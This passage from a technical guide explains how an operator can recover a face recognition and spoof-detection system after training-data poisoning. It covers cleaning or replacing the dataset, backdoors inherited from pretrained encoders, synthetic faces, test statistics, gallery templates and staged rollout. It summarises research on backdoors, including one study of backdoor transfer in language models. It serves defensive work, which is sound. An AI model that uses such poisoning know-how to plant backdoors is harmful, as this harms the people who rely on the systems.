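so x is about 7,100. That is a large collection effort but a feasible one. It won't correct systematic labelling errors, such as a supplier's habit of mixing up people from that group, because the old mistakes stay in the data.

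If the supplier copied people's photos from websites without asking them, adding new images collected with proper consent doesn't fix the dataset's legal problem. Li and colleagues write that reusing stored faces to update a model is typically prohibited without explicit consent and strict compliance measures. The exact rules depend on the country and the purpose, so the operator should get legal advice before training. If a court or regulator later orders the operator to delete the old images, the operator may have to replace every model trained on them, including the one trained on the enriched dataset.

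## Retraining on an entirely new dataset, and how the two choices compare

Retraining on an entirely new dataset can eliminate poison that cleaning missed and photos that the operator had no right to use, two problems that enrichment leaves in place. However, it requires a large collection effort, and the operator loses much of what it knew about the old images. The new dataset removes the old poison only if it is independent of the old dataset.

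### What makes a dataset independent

By definition, a new dataset reuses none of the old images. The operator should also check that the two datasets don't share contributors, a labelling model or pretrained weights, because any of these can reintroduce the poison.

Public face datasets with different names can share many images. MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are both cleaned versions of Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, so an operator who replaced one with the other would get many of the same photos back. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 synthetic face datasets, notes that the large Glint360K collection contains images from the older CASIA-WebFace. Perceptual hashes will find most copies. The same people can appear in both datasets without harm, as long as the photos and their labels come from different sources.

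Contributors are harder to check than images. If the attacker worked for a labelling contractor, a new supplier may have hired the same contractor. The operator should ask every supplier to name its subcontractors and check whether any of them worked on the old dataset.

Developers of large datasets often use a recognition model to sort photos by person. A backdoored model would file photos of everyone who wears the trigger under one name, recreating the main poisoning attack that Le Roux and colleagues tested. The attacker would only have to submit photos with the trigger, because the operator's software would add the false labels. An independent model should therefore do the sorting.

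### Backdoors inherited from a pretrained model

A backdoor can also come from the weights that training starts with, even when every new image is clean. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on general images in *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025). They used encoders, which are networks that convert images into features, that five published attacks had poisoned. They trained a small three-layer classifier on top of each encoder, using only clean images and leaving the encoder unchanged.

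| Attack on the encoder | Combinations of datasets tested | ASR after training on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 6 | 97.6–99.6% |
| DRUPE | 6 | 80.5–98.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 1 | 58.5% |
| CTRL | 3 | 6.5–44.9% |
| SSLBackdoor | 1 | 36.5% |

The backdoor survives because the poisoned encoder maps any image containing the trigger to features like those of the attacker's chosen class. The classifier learns from clean images to associate those features with that class, so it assigns images with the trigger to it too. In one test, a traffic sign classifier correctly labeled 81% of ordinary images and gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.6% of images with the trigger.

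These were small pictures of objects, signs and digits, and the encoder stayed frozen. Training all the weights might weaken the backdoor, but fine-tuning does not reliably remove one. Face recognition training sets contain millions of images, so the models can start from random weights, which avoids the risk. Spoof detectors have much smaller training sets and often start from weights trained on general images, so they are more exposed.

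Training only the last few layers also makes poison in the new images harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tried six detection methods on a poisoned dataset after training this way with a clean encoder. Activation clustering found 72% of the poisoned images from one attack and none from another. After each method removed the images it flagged, the attack success rate (ASR) was still at least 39%.

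An operator who cannot avoid a suspect encoder may be able to repair it. Zhang and colleagues' method uses a small set of trusted images to identify the parts of the encoder that matter for its intended task, then resets and retrains the rest, which is less than 10% of the weights. The ASR fell to 4% or less in all seventeen combinations in the table. Accuracy rose in most of them but fell by 13 percentage points in one. The method has not been shown to work on faces, so starting from clean weights is safer.

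### People who consented

Photographing volunteers gives the operator the most control. Staff can recruit people of the ages and skin tones the old dataset lacked, photograph them with the cameras the system will use, and make sure nobody wears a trigger. They also know where each image came from and have confirmed its label in person.

Collecting images from volunteers is hard to do at a large scale. If the operator recruits 80,000 people, as in the earlier illustrations, pays each of them $20 and needs 15 minutes of staff time per person, the total is $1,600,000 and 20,000 staff-hours. A single session also shows how a face changes with pose and light but not with age, so some volunteers would have to return years later.

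A spoof detector needs far fewer people because it doesn't learn to tell individuals apart. At the same rates, 600 volunteers would take 150 staff-hours and cost $12,000, plus the cost of making the fakes. Collecting data with consent is therefore realistic for spoof detectors, test sets and clean reference sets, but few operators could afford it for a whole recognition model.

Consent is a strong legal basis, but the GDPR lets people withdraw it. The operator should record which images belong to which consent form, so that staff can find and delete a person's images if they withdraw. Collecting photos through a phone app is cheaper than inviting people to a studio, but it lets attackers submit altered photos or join several times under different names. Joining under different names adds false labels to the dataset, even if the photos contain no trigger.

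### Licensed collections

Buying or licensing photos is faster than recruiting volunteers, but a licence to use a photo does not mean that the person in it consented. For example, the developers of FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 faces, collected photos from Flickr that the photographers had released under permissive licences. Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider this a significant step forward from scraping without permission, but the people in the photos may never have consented.

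An operator buying a face dataset should ask the supplier for evidence that the subjects agreed to biometric training, as well as proof of copyright. The price depends partly on what the collection contains. A recognition model needs several photos of each person, so a million portraits of a million different people would be a poor purchase at any price. Before signing, the operator should get counts by age, skin tone and camera, and check them against a random sample.

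A licensed collection concentrates the poisoning risk in one company. That company may have bought its images from dozens of others, and its signature proves only that nobody changed the files after it signed them. A useful contract requires a hash and a contributor identifier for every image and a description of the labelling process, and it gives the buyer the right to have a contributor's images replaced if any prove to be poisoned.

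### Images gathered from the web

The web is the largest source of real faces. WebFace260M contains 260 million images of four million people, and its smaller subset, WebFace4M, consists of celebrity photos its developers found through an image search engine. The subjects did not consent. Coverage is also uneven because celebrities appear mostly in well-lit professional photos, while a bank's customers may take selfies in dim rooms.

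Publishers can withdraw such datasets. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of 100,000 people, and took down its website in 2019 amid growing ethical concerns, without clearly explaining why. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked sixteen well-known training sets of real faces in 2025, the original publishers no longer distributed ten of them, three had always been private, and the other three were still available.

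Developers still use derivatives of withdrawn datasets. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 pretrained models. Seventeen had been trained on real faces, 15 of them on Glint360K, MS1MV2 or MS1MV3. A company that buys a recognition model in 2026 may therefore get one trained on images from a withdrawn dataset, and should ask the supplier what training data was used.

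Withdrawal also creates a security problem. Other people often redistribute datasets that the publisher has taken down, and without the publisher's hashes, the operator cannot tell whether someone has altered the copy.

Collecting new images from the web also brings back the risk that an attacker buys expired domains, which Carlini and colleagues described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. At the 0.01% share mentioned earlier, a list of 5,000,000 faces would contain 500 of the attacker's images. The backdoor that Le Roux and colleagues tested failed at that rate, but an attacker could add more images by publishing pages that rank highly in searches for a celebrity's name.

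The law is a further obstacle, since the GDPR and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act both protect face data used to identify people. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. An operator should get legal advice on how these rules apply to a training set before downloading it.

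### Synthetic faces

Synthetic datasets contain computer-generated pictures of people who do not exist. Some developers render three-dimensional head models, as in a video game. Most now train a generator on real photos. The generator is often a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. It then makes several pictures of each artificial person with different poses, lighting and expressions.

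Models trained on synthetic faces have quickly become more accurate. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 74.75% for a model trained on SynFace, an early synthetic dataset, compared with 94.79% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.93% for a model trained on 12 million synthetic images, slightly higher than the CASIA-WebFace result.

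The table combines their results with those that Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected from other papers. In every test, the model must decide whether two photos show the same person, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The three-benchmark average covers LFW, which has ordinary photos of celebrities, CFP-FP, which pairs front and side views, and AgeDB-30, which pairs photos taken about 30 years apart. The five-benchmark average adds CPLFW, which has larger differences in pose, and CALFW, which has differences in age.

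| Training set | Faces | Images | Average, three benchmarks | Average, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glint360K | Real | 17 million | 99.1% | Not given |
| MS1MV2 | Real | 5.8 million | 98.7% | Not given |
| VariFace, large version | Synthetic | 6 million | 97.2% | 95.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 0.5 million | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| VFace300K, by Wu and colleagues | Synthetic | 12 million | Not given | 94.9% |
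| VariFace, small version | Synthetic | 0.5 million | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| DigiFace-1M | Synthetic, rendered | 1.2 million | 88.1% | 85.3% |

Claims that synthetic faces now match real ones are usually based on matching CASIA-WebFace, a 2014 dataset of half a million images. At that size, real faces still have a small advantage. The gap is wider against the datasets that developers use. The best synthetic set in the table, which its developers have not released, produced errors in 2.8% of comparisons, about three times as many as Glint360K. More images may not close the gap. When Wu and colleagues expanded their dataset from 4 million to 12 million images, accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

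These benchmarks are also easier than a real security setting. Most use about 3,000 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million. Wu and colleagues found that only one of eleven synthetic datasets produced a model that did better than guessing on identical twins, and only slightly. They attribute this to generators counting a face as a new person only if its embedding is sufficiently different from everyone else's. Twins' embeddings are too similar to meet that rule, so the model never learns from such pairs.

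Results for different ethnic groups show a similar gap. On RFW, a benchmark with separate tests for four groups, a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M was 98.3% accurate on African faces and 99.1% on Caucasian ones. Training on the large version of VariFace gave 93.6% and 95.9%, and training on Vec2Face, the best publicly available synthetic dataset, gave 84.2% and 90.3%. An operator who replaced a large real dataset with Vec2Face to reduce bias would probably increase it.

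Developers can in principle balance a synthetic dataset, because they choose how many people of each kind to generate. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) did this in *SynthFaces*, producing 150,000 images of about 15,000 artificial people. They measured how far their dataset and four datasets of real people were from an even spread of age, race and gender, where zero is perfectly even. SynthFaces scored 0.048, and the datasets of real people scored between 0.45 and 0.58.

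The generator still produced artificial people who looked too much alike in groups that were rare in its own training data, and Karpukhin and colleagues had to remove many of these people. Asking an ordinary image generator for a balanced set of faces worked even less well. The groups were fairly even in size, but the people within them were much more alike than those in SynthFaces. An equal number of images from each group therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

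The legal advantage also depends on how the developers made the faces. DigiFace-1M is based on scans of 511 people who consented, but its pictures look unnatural and models trained on it have low accuracy. Digi2Real uses another generator to make the same faces more realistic, which raises average accuracy on the five benchmarks from 83.5% to 88.1% with a dataset of similar size. But that generator was trained on faces scraped from the web. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found synthetic faces in Vec2Face, IDiff-Face and IDNet that may be too similar to real people in CASIA-WebFace.

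One estimate they cite puts the cost of rendering at $7,200 per 100,000 images, so 5,000,000 images would cost $360,000. That is much less than paying the 80,000 volunteers in the earlier example, but the volunteers' data would produce a better model.

Generated images can also be connected to the old attack. The generator by Wu and colleagues creates faces from features that a pretrained recognition model extracts. If an operator used the backdoored model to extract them, the new data would lose the independence that justified buying it. Synthetic faces are also a poor choice for a spoof detector's "live" class, because the detector could learn to accept deepfakes as genuine.

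Real photos are still needed to set the match threshold. In their 2026 benchmark study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared how 24 models scored on synthetic and real test sets. For the two best synthetic sets, the scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those on real sets at the equal error rate, but only about 0.8 when the threshold allowed no false matches.

### Enriched and new data compared

This comparison combines separate results with reasoning about how each choice works, because neither the poisoning experiments of Le Roux and colleagues nor the dataset comparisons in *Beyond Real Faces* test both repairs on the same poisoned system.

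| Question | Enriched dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Does old poison remain? | Possibly, because cleaning can miss some | No, if the images, contributors, labelling model and weights are all independent |
| Can new poison enter? | Yes, through the added images, but reviewers can examine this small share closely | Yes, through any image in the dataset |
| Accuracy | Likely to stay close to the old level, since most of the data remain | Likely to fall if the dataset is much smaller or mostly synthetic |
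| Coverage of people and cameras | Keeps the old strengths and fills chosen gaps | The operator can plan it from the start but may lose rare cases that the old data covered |
| Time | About 700 hours to review 500,000 added images, plus cleaning | About 7,000 hours to review 5,000,000 images, plus collection |
| Cost | Mainly cleaning and targeted collection | Mainly licences, payments to volunteers or image generation |
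| Legal position | Any problem with the old photos remains | Can start with documented consent, but scraping creates new problems |
| Explaining a change in results | Easier, because most of the data stayed the same | Harder, because everything changed at once |

The last row matters most when the new model does badly. If false rejections of older customers double after enrichment, the operator can remove the added images and train again. After a complete replacement, the cause might be the age range, the cameras, the labels or the smaller number of images. Training the same network with the same settings on both datasets at least rules out a software change as the cause.

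### A verified core with part of the old data

An operator can also combine a new core of verified images with old images whose history is well documented. The operator then admits only images they have good reason to trust, whereas cleaning usually keeps every image that nobody has shown to be poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this approach. Their method first selects the most trustworthy 1% of images in each class, which are those that stay in the largest group and keep the same neighbours across several layers of the network. In 212 of 225 tests, this selection contained no poisoned images. The method then adds more images in stages and trains on them. The researchers report that it kept the attack success rate below 10% against poisoned data, poisoned encoders, and both at once when they shared a trigger.

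Their results also show the danger of adding too much data to the selected set. When the set reached 20% of the data, at most about 0.35% of its images were poisoned in any test. At 50%, one set of 2,500 images included 82 of the dataset's 125 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 3.3%, compared with 2.5% in the original data. An operator using such a method should stop early, even if that leaves a smaller training set.

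The automatic selection does not transfer directly to faces, because with about 62 images of each person, 1% is less than one image. Records are a better basis for choosing old face images. The operator might require a known contributor, a hash that has not changed since delivery, and a delivery date before the attack. The operator would then quarantine any image that fails one of these conditions, even if it looks normal.

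Mixing sources may also help accuracy. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that the best results in the first FRCSyn competition came from training on a mixture of synthetic and real faces. The competition did not involve poisoned data, so the result supports mixing only as a way to make a model accurate.

The operator should first train a model on the core alone, then train another on the core and the old images. If investigators know the trigger and it works only on the second model, the old images are the likely source. The operator can also fall back on the core-only model, although it will probably be less accurate.

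### One operator in three situations

Suppose a bank verifies customers with a recognition model trained on 5 million images of 80,000 people, and has a separate spoof detector. The best choice depends on what its investigators find.

#### Poison traced to one contributor

Investigators trace 5,000 poisoned images to one contributor, who delivered 200,000 images in March. The bank still has the February version of the dataset, and its hashes show that nobody changed the older images.

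The bank should remove all 200,000 images in the batch, including those that look harmless. This removes only 4% of its data, and the bank doesn't have to rely on a detector to find every poisoned image. It can then add replacement photos from another source and retrain the model from scratch. An entirely new dataset would cost far more, might reduce accuracy, and would add little protection against this attack.

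The choice would change if the contributor also labelled other suppliers' images, or if investigators found the trigger outside the March delivery. The bank should also check which groups of people are in the photos it is removing. If the contributor supplied most of the photos of people over 70, the replacements must cover that group before the new model enters service.

#### Poison of unknown extent

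Now suppose the poisoned images came from several contributors and the bank has no trustworthy earlier version. It might try to estimate the damage by inspecting a random sample. If reviewers examine n images and find no poison, they can be about 95% confident that the poisoning rate is below

3 / n

A clean sample of 3,000 images would therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. That isn't enough, because the backdoor that Le Roux and colleagues tested still worked more than 96% of the time at that rate. The backdoor failed at 0.01%, but reviewers would need a clean sample of 30,000 images to show that the rate is probably below that level.

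The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned image. If they noticed only 14%, roughly the rate in the annotator study mentioned earlier, they would need to review about 214,000 images. Reviewing more images would not help against a trigger that nobody can see.

The bank should therefore not rely on the whole of the old dataset. If it can license 1,000,000 independent images and has reliable records for 2,000,000 of the old ones, the mixed option gives it 3,000,000 images and leaves the remaining 3,000,000 old images in quarantine. If it has no reliable records, it should use only new data and train from random weights. It may have to accept lower accuracy, and it should use another means of identification for high-risk decisions until the new model is good enough.

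If the bank recovered a backup from before the attack and its hashes were valid, enrichment would become attractive again. The bank would need a different supplier if the new one turned out to use the same labelling contractor, because buying more images from it could reintroduce poisoned data.

#### A new spoof and no poisoning

In the last case, attackers get past the spoof detector with a new kind of mask, and investigators find no sign of poisoning. The bank should keep its old spoof data, add verified examples of the mask and matching genuine sessions, and fine-tune the detector on the combined data. The recognition model and the gallery can stay as they are.

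Replacing the spoof data would probably make the detector worse at catching printed photos and replayed videos, since most examples of these attacks are in the old dataset. It would also take months, and the mask would continue to work during that time.

A new spoof dataset would make sense if the bank had no legal right to keep the old faces, or if it had replaced all its cameras and the old images no longer resembled what the detector receives. If reviewers found fakes with a shared pattern among the images labelled "live", that would suggest poisoning after all, and the bank would have to clean or replace the spoof data and retrain the detector from weights it trusts.

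## Testing the retrained model and returning it to service

Whichever dataset the operator chose, the retrained model may still contain the backdoor, and it may have new faults. The operator should test the model before using it for real decisions, and should write down the pass marks before the first test, because after months of work everyone involved will want the model to pass.

The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so an early failure saves the cost of the later ones.

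| Test | Material | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. FMR and FNMR | Photos of people who are not in the training set | Either rate is above its limit at the threshold the system will use |
| 2. The same rates by demographic group and camera | The same photos, divided up | One group or phone model does much worse than the rest |
| 3. Each type of spoof | Fakes of every type, with genuine sessions | Any single type exceeds its limit |
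| 4. The original attack and variants of it | Incident material kept out of training, and recreated attacks | The attack still works more often than it does on a clean model |
| 5. Backdoor tests | Trigger reconstruction and an independent model, as used on the old model | An unusually small trigger, or disagreements concentrated on a few people |
| 6. Comparison with the old model | The same cases run through both | New errors concentrated in one kind of case |

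### Accuracy at the threshold in use

The operator should divide photos by person, so that nobody in the test set also appears in training. If engineers train five candidate models and choose the one with the best test result, part of its lead will be luck. They should use one set to choose the model and another to test it once at the end.

Many papers summarise accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which can be misleading because it averages over all possible thresholds. In *QFacePlacement* (Bhatia, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a small learned matcher had a better area under the curve than cosine similarity on a benchmark that pairs front and side views. But at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the learned matcher accepted only 1.0% of genuine pairs, while cosine similarity accepted 17.3%.

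Testing at a strict threshold takes a lot of people. In the earlier audit example, 10,000 people produced about 50 false matches at an FMR of 1 in a million, enough for a usable estimate. A demographic group of 500 people gives only 124,750 pairs, so the tester would probably find no false matches in that group even if its FMR were five times too high. Getting 3 million pairs takes about 2,450 people, and even that is a minimum because pairs that share a person are not independent.

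Each group needs to be tested even when results from another product are available. Ngan and colleagues set each spoof detector's threshold so that it wrongly rejected about 3% of white men who weren't spoofing, then measured how often it wrongly rejected people in other groups. The differences between groups varied from one algorithm to another, and no group was consistently worse off.

Testers also have to count the photos that the system fails to process. If it cannot process 2% of genuine photos and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, it turns away about 3% of genuine users. Testers who left out the failures would report a rate of 1%.

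### Why an average can hide a failure

A spoof detector's average error depends on which fakes the tester included. The table shows how one algorithm from the company ID R&D performed in the NIST test when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images.

| Attack | Images | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% |
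| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 42% |

The detector missed about 0.4% of attacks in the first three rows combined and about 25% in all six. In a smaller comparison of still images with video, Ngan and colleagues pooled 79 attack images, 54 of them replays, and the same algorithm missed 5%. All three averages are correct, but none shows that an attacker with a type 4 fake succeeds 42% of the time.

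The operator should therefore set a limit for each type of attack and reject the detector if it exceeds any of them. A weighted average makes sense for estimating total losses if the operator knows how common each attack is, but attackers will move to whichever type works best.

### How many attacks are enough

No successful attacks in a test does not mean a success rate of zero. The 3/n rule for inspecting training images applies here too, provided the attacks are independent. If each one succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

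(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If all 300 test attacks fail, the operator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. One success in 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%.

Published tables can understate the uncertainty when a test records no misses. For the best algorithm on silicone masks, Ngan and colleagues give a miss rate of "0 ± 0". They calculated the margin by repeatedly resampling the results, which always gives a margin of zero when the results contain no misses. The test had 207 mask images, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 1.4%, if the images were independent.

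They often aren't, because a mask's material and shape do not change between attempts. Suppose testers use ten masks 30 times each and every attempt fails. If each mask either always works or never does, the 300 attempts are worth only ten, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of attempts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per mask and ρ is the correlation between attempts with the same mask. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 19.

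Testing with more masks is therefore more useful than repeating attempts with the same ones. The nylon-mask study described earlier had over 51,000 attack images but only 28 masks. Even if a detector had caught every image, the upper bound on its chance of missing a new mask of that kind would be about 10%.

### Repeating the original attack

The operator should first test the retrained model on the incident images kept out of training, then recreate the attack in front of the system's cameras. An authorised tester has to run an injection attack through the complete service, because feeding stored images straight to the model bypasses the app and device checks that were supposed to stop the attack.

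Testers can use variants of the original attack to check whether the repair covers more than one example. For a mask, they can vary the lighting, distance, phone and wearer, and try masks from another maker. For a trigger, they can vary its size, colour and position, and enrol the accomplice on a different day from the attacker's visit. If the new model rejects the original beige sticky note but accepts a yellow one, it has probably kept part of the backdoor.

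Sample size is a problem here too. Twenty-five volunteers wearing the trigger form 300 pairs, but each volunteer appears in 24 of them. Getting 300 pairs with no one in common would take 600 people.

Some triggers also fool clean models, as the patterned mask did. The testers should run the same pairs through a model known to be clean, and repeat the test with a harmless object of similar size. If 3% of pairs containing the trigger match on both the new model and the clean one, the cause is probably a general weakness rather than leftover poison. The operator still has to address that weakness, perhaps by requiring bare faces, but retraining again would not help.

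If investigators never identified the trigger, they cannot run this test. The operator then has only the general backdoor tests, which cannot prove that a recognition model is clean, so it has good reason to keep a second means of identification for high-risk decisions.

### Comparing the old and new models

Running the old and new models on the same cases, at the same false match rate (FMR), shows changes that don't appear in the error totals. If the old model wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 genuine pairs, the new one wrongly rejects 90, and 30 of these errors are common to both, then the new model corrects 70 errors and introduces 60.

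| | New model accepts | New model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old model accepts | 9,840 | 60 |
| Old model rejects | 70 | 30 |

The new model fixes 70 errors and introduces 60. Chance could easily produce a difference of ten, since the standard error of the difference is about √(70 + 60), or 11. The 60 new errors matter more than the small improvement. If 45 of them come from one phone model, the new training set probably has too few photos taken with that phone.

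The labels in this comparison must come from verified identities. If the tester instead treats every session the old model accepted as genuine, the test will count an error when the new model correctly rejects an attacker the old one accepted.

### Why the gallery needs new templates

Training makes a recognition model place photos of the same person close together, but the direction in which it places them is arbitrary. For example, the earlier made-up embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. A second model might rotate everything by 90 degrees and produce (−4, 3) and (−3, 4) for the same two photos. Their similarity is still 0.96, so the second model is just as good. But if the system compares (3, 4) from the first model with (−3, 4) from the second, the similarity is only 0.28.

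The same thing happens with real models. Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, trained ten copies of the same network on the same data with the same settings. The copies were almost equally accurate. But two photos of the same person, each embedded by a different copy, typically scored lower than photos of different people embedded by a single copy.

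This is why the operator has to recompute the gallery. At 5 milliseconds each, processing 1,000,000 enrolment photos takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Replacing missing photos takes much longer. If the operator is missing 10% of the photos, 100,000 people must enrol again, which takes 25,000 hours at 15 minutes of staff time each. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, note that the original images may no longer be available because of privacy concerns or storage limits.

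The photos should first pass the gallery audit. The operator should write the new templates to a separate gallery and record the model version with each one. Customers whose old templates had adapted to their ageing faces may have more trouble at first, because the new template comes from the original photo.

Attackers can also exploit re-enrolment. If the service invites people to take a new photo after logging in with the old model, an attacker who can fool that model can enrol permanently. The service should require a different means of identification before accepting the new photo.

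### Converting old templates

An operator without the photos could try to convert the old templates mathematically. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) ran the same photos through pairs of independently trained models and calculated the linear transformation that best turned one model's embeddings into the other's. They then tested the transformation on people whose photos they had not used to calculate it.

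Before template conversion, searches across face recognition models found the right person less than 1% of the time. Afterwards, the models accepted about 97% of genuine pairs on one set of news photos, 89% on a set of web photos and 47% to 74% on a third set, all at a false match rate of 1%. That rate is 10,000 times NIST's default of 1 in a million, so converted templates are too unreliable to be the only check for access. They could help sort customers during the changeover if each login also requires a second form of identification.

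Conversion also preserves tampering. If an attacker replaced a customer's template with one of the attacker's own face, the converted template will still match the attacker. Operators should also continue to treat stolen templates as sensitive after retraining. Bhatta and colleagues argue that replacing the model makes a stolen template useless, but Rubab and colleagues point out that an attacker with embeddings from both systems could estimate the transformation between them.

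### Backward-compatible training

A different solution is to train the new model so that its embeddings work with the old templates. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, introduced this method and tested it on faces. During training, a recognition model has a classifier that stores a direction for each person. Shen and colleagues kept the old classifier fixed and trained the new model to minimise

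error with the new classifier + λ × error with the old classifier

The second term penalises the new model for moving people away from the directions the old model used, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The old model trained on half of the people in the dataset and the new one on all of them. The verification column below gives the share of genuine comparisons accepted at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The search column gives the share of enrolled people found when 1% of searches for unenrolled people return a match.

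| Model for the new photo | Model for the stored template | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| New, trained freely | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, compatible | Old | 80.3–80.6% | 67.2–70.7% |
| New, compatible | New, compatible | 85.0–85.6% | 73.6–74.4% |
| New, trained freely | New, trained freely | 87.0% | 76.9% |

The compatible model improved on the old one immediately, without new templates, but its improvement in verification was only 26% to 30% of what recomputing the gallery with a freely trained model would give. Even with a recomputed gallery, the compatible models wrongly rejected 11% to 15% more genuine pairs than the freely trained one. In one test where the old and new models used different kinds of training objective, the new model did worse against the old templates than the old model had.

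Later researchers have tried to reduce this drawback. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) loosens the requirement that new embeddings align strictly with the old ones. Biondi and colleagues instead fix the directions for all classes in advance, at equal angles to one another, and use them for every version of the model. They prove that successive versions are then compatible on average, assuming that each update makes the classes more compact. The embedding must have one fewer number than there are classes, so 80,000 people would require 79,999 numbers instead of 512. The method would therefore need changes before it could work for a large face recognition model.

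With compatible training, the operator can also replace old embeddings gradually while the new model already handles searches, as *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) describes. Until all of them are replaced, the gallery contains templates from both models, and their scores may follow different distributions. A single threshold could then give an FMR of 1 in a million for one kind of template and 1 in 100,000 for the other, so the operator should measure each separately. Reusing an old index "defers, never avoids" the work of recomputing it, according to the title of *When the Bill Falls* (2026).

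### Can compatibility carry a fault across?

Tying a new model to a compromised one could bring back the problem that the operator retrained to remove, most obviously through the training data. The basic form of Shen and colleagues' method applies the second term to the old training images, and any poisoned images left among them can teach the new model the trigger again.

The old model's outputs may also pass a backdoor to the new model, though this is less certain. One version of the method, knowledge distillation, trains the new model to reproduce the old one's predictions. *BackWeak* (2025) describes image classifiers whose backdoor passes to a new model through slightly altered predictions on ordinary images. But this may require an attacker who planned for it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that in language models, earlier backdoors mostly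 did not transfer, while one designed to transfer did.

Stored templates are a third route for an attacker. A retrained model that is compatible with the old templates is supposed to match people to them, so it will also match an attacker to any template the attacker overwrote.

None of these studies trained a compatible face recognition model against a poisoned one, so the size of the risk is unknown. After a suspected backdoor, the operator should train the new model without making it compatible with the old one, then recompute the gallery. Removing the connection to the old model is worth the 83 minutes of computing. Compatible training is more reasonable when the old model is clean and the operator only wants better accuracy. An operator replacing only the spoof detector does not face this choice, because a spoof detector has no gallery.

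### Resetting the match threshold

The new model also needs its own match threshold. Bhatta and colleagues found that copies of one common type of network could share a threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, but they had trained all the copies on the same data. The old threshold may not give the same FMR for a model trained on cleaned or new data.

To set the threshold, the operator scores many pairs of different people, none of whom should be in the final test set. With 50 million pairs and a target of 1 false match per million, at most 50 pairs may match, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 51st-highest score. Before that, a reviewer should check the top-scoring pairs. If 20 of them each show one person enrolled under two names, the threshold would be too strict and needlessly reject genuine users.

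### Running the new model without acting on it

Next, the operator can run the new model on live sessions while the existing system continues to make the decisions. Staff should not see the new model's scores, which might influence their judgement. This stage reveals problems that prepared tests miss, such as an app version that crops faces differently.

Live sessions usually lack reliable labels, but customers who confirm their identity in a second way provide some. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 people a day do this for high-risk decisions. If the new model would have rejected 150 of them, its false non-match rate (FNMR) is about 1.5%, which exceeds the 1% limit in NIST's guidelines. The operator should find the cause before anyone depends on the model.

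### Returning to service in stages

The new model can then start making low-risk decisions for 1% of customers, then for 10%, 50% and finally all of them. The operator should choose the customers at random and keep each one on the same model, so that nobody is accepted once and rejected the next time because the models differ. High-risk decisions should keep their second check until the rollout is complete.

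Smaller increases in FNMR are easier to detect at larger stages. In a service with 200,000 genuine checks a day, the 1% stage handles 2,000, so an FNMR of 1% means about 20 rejections. This number varies by four or five by chance. A doubling to 40 would be noticeable within a day, but a rise to 24 would not. At the 10% stage, the same proportional increase would be from 200 to 240, which is large enough to notice.

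A first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the retrained model resists attacks. If 0.1% of sessions are attacks, the 1% stage has about two a day, or 28 in two weeks. Even if the operator knew that all 28 had failed, the true success rate could still be about 10%. The evidence on spoofing therefore has to come mainly from the deliberate tests.

Other programs that use the embeddings or scores, such as a search for duplicate customers, also need to change. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that changing embeddings often takes months or even quarters because of such dependencies. The paper describes a job-matching system, but a bank with several programs that use its face embeddings could have similar delays.

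During the change, every new enrolment and deletion must reach both galleries. Otherwise, staff could suspend an accomplice's record in one gallery and leave it active in the other.

### Written conditions for withdrawal

Before the first stage, the operator should decide what would make it withdraw the model and who can order the withdrawal at night or on a weekend. The limits below are examples.

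| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Anyone gets in with the original attack or a variant | Stop using the new model for all decisions |
| The FNMR among verified customers exceeds 1.5% for two days | Stay at the current stage and investigate |
| One phone model has twice the overall FNMR in at least 1,000 checks | Move its users to another means of identification |
| The two galleries contain different people | Stop enrolments until staff have corrected them |

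To make withdrawal possible, the operator has to keep either an older model that predates the poisoning or enough staff to run the fallback.

### Records of the change

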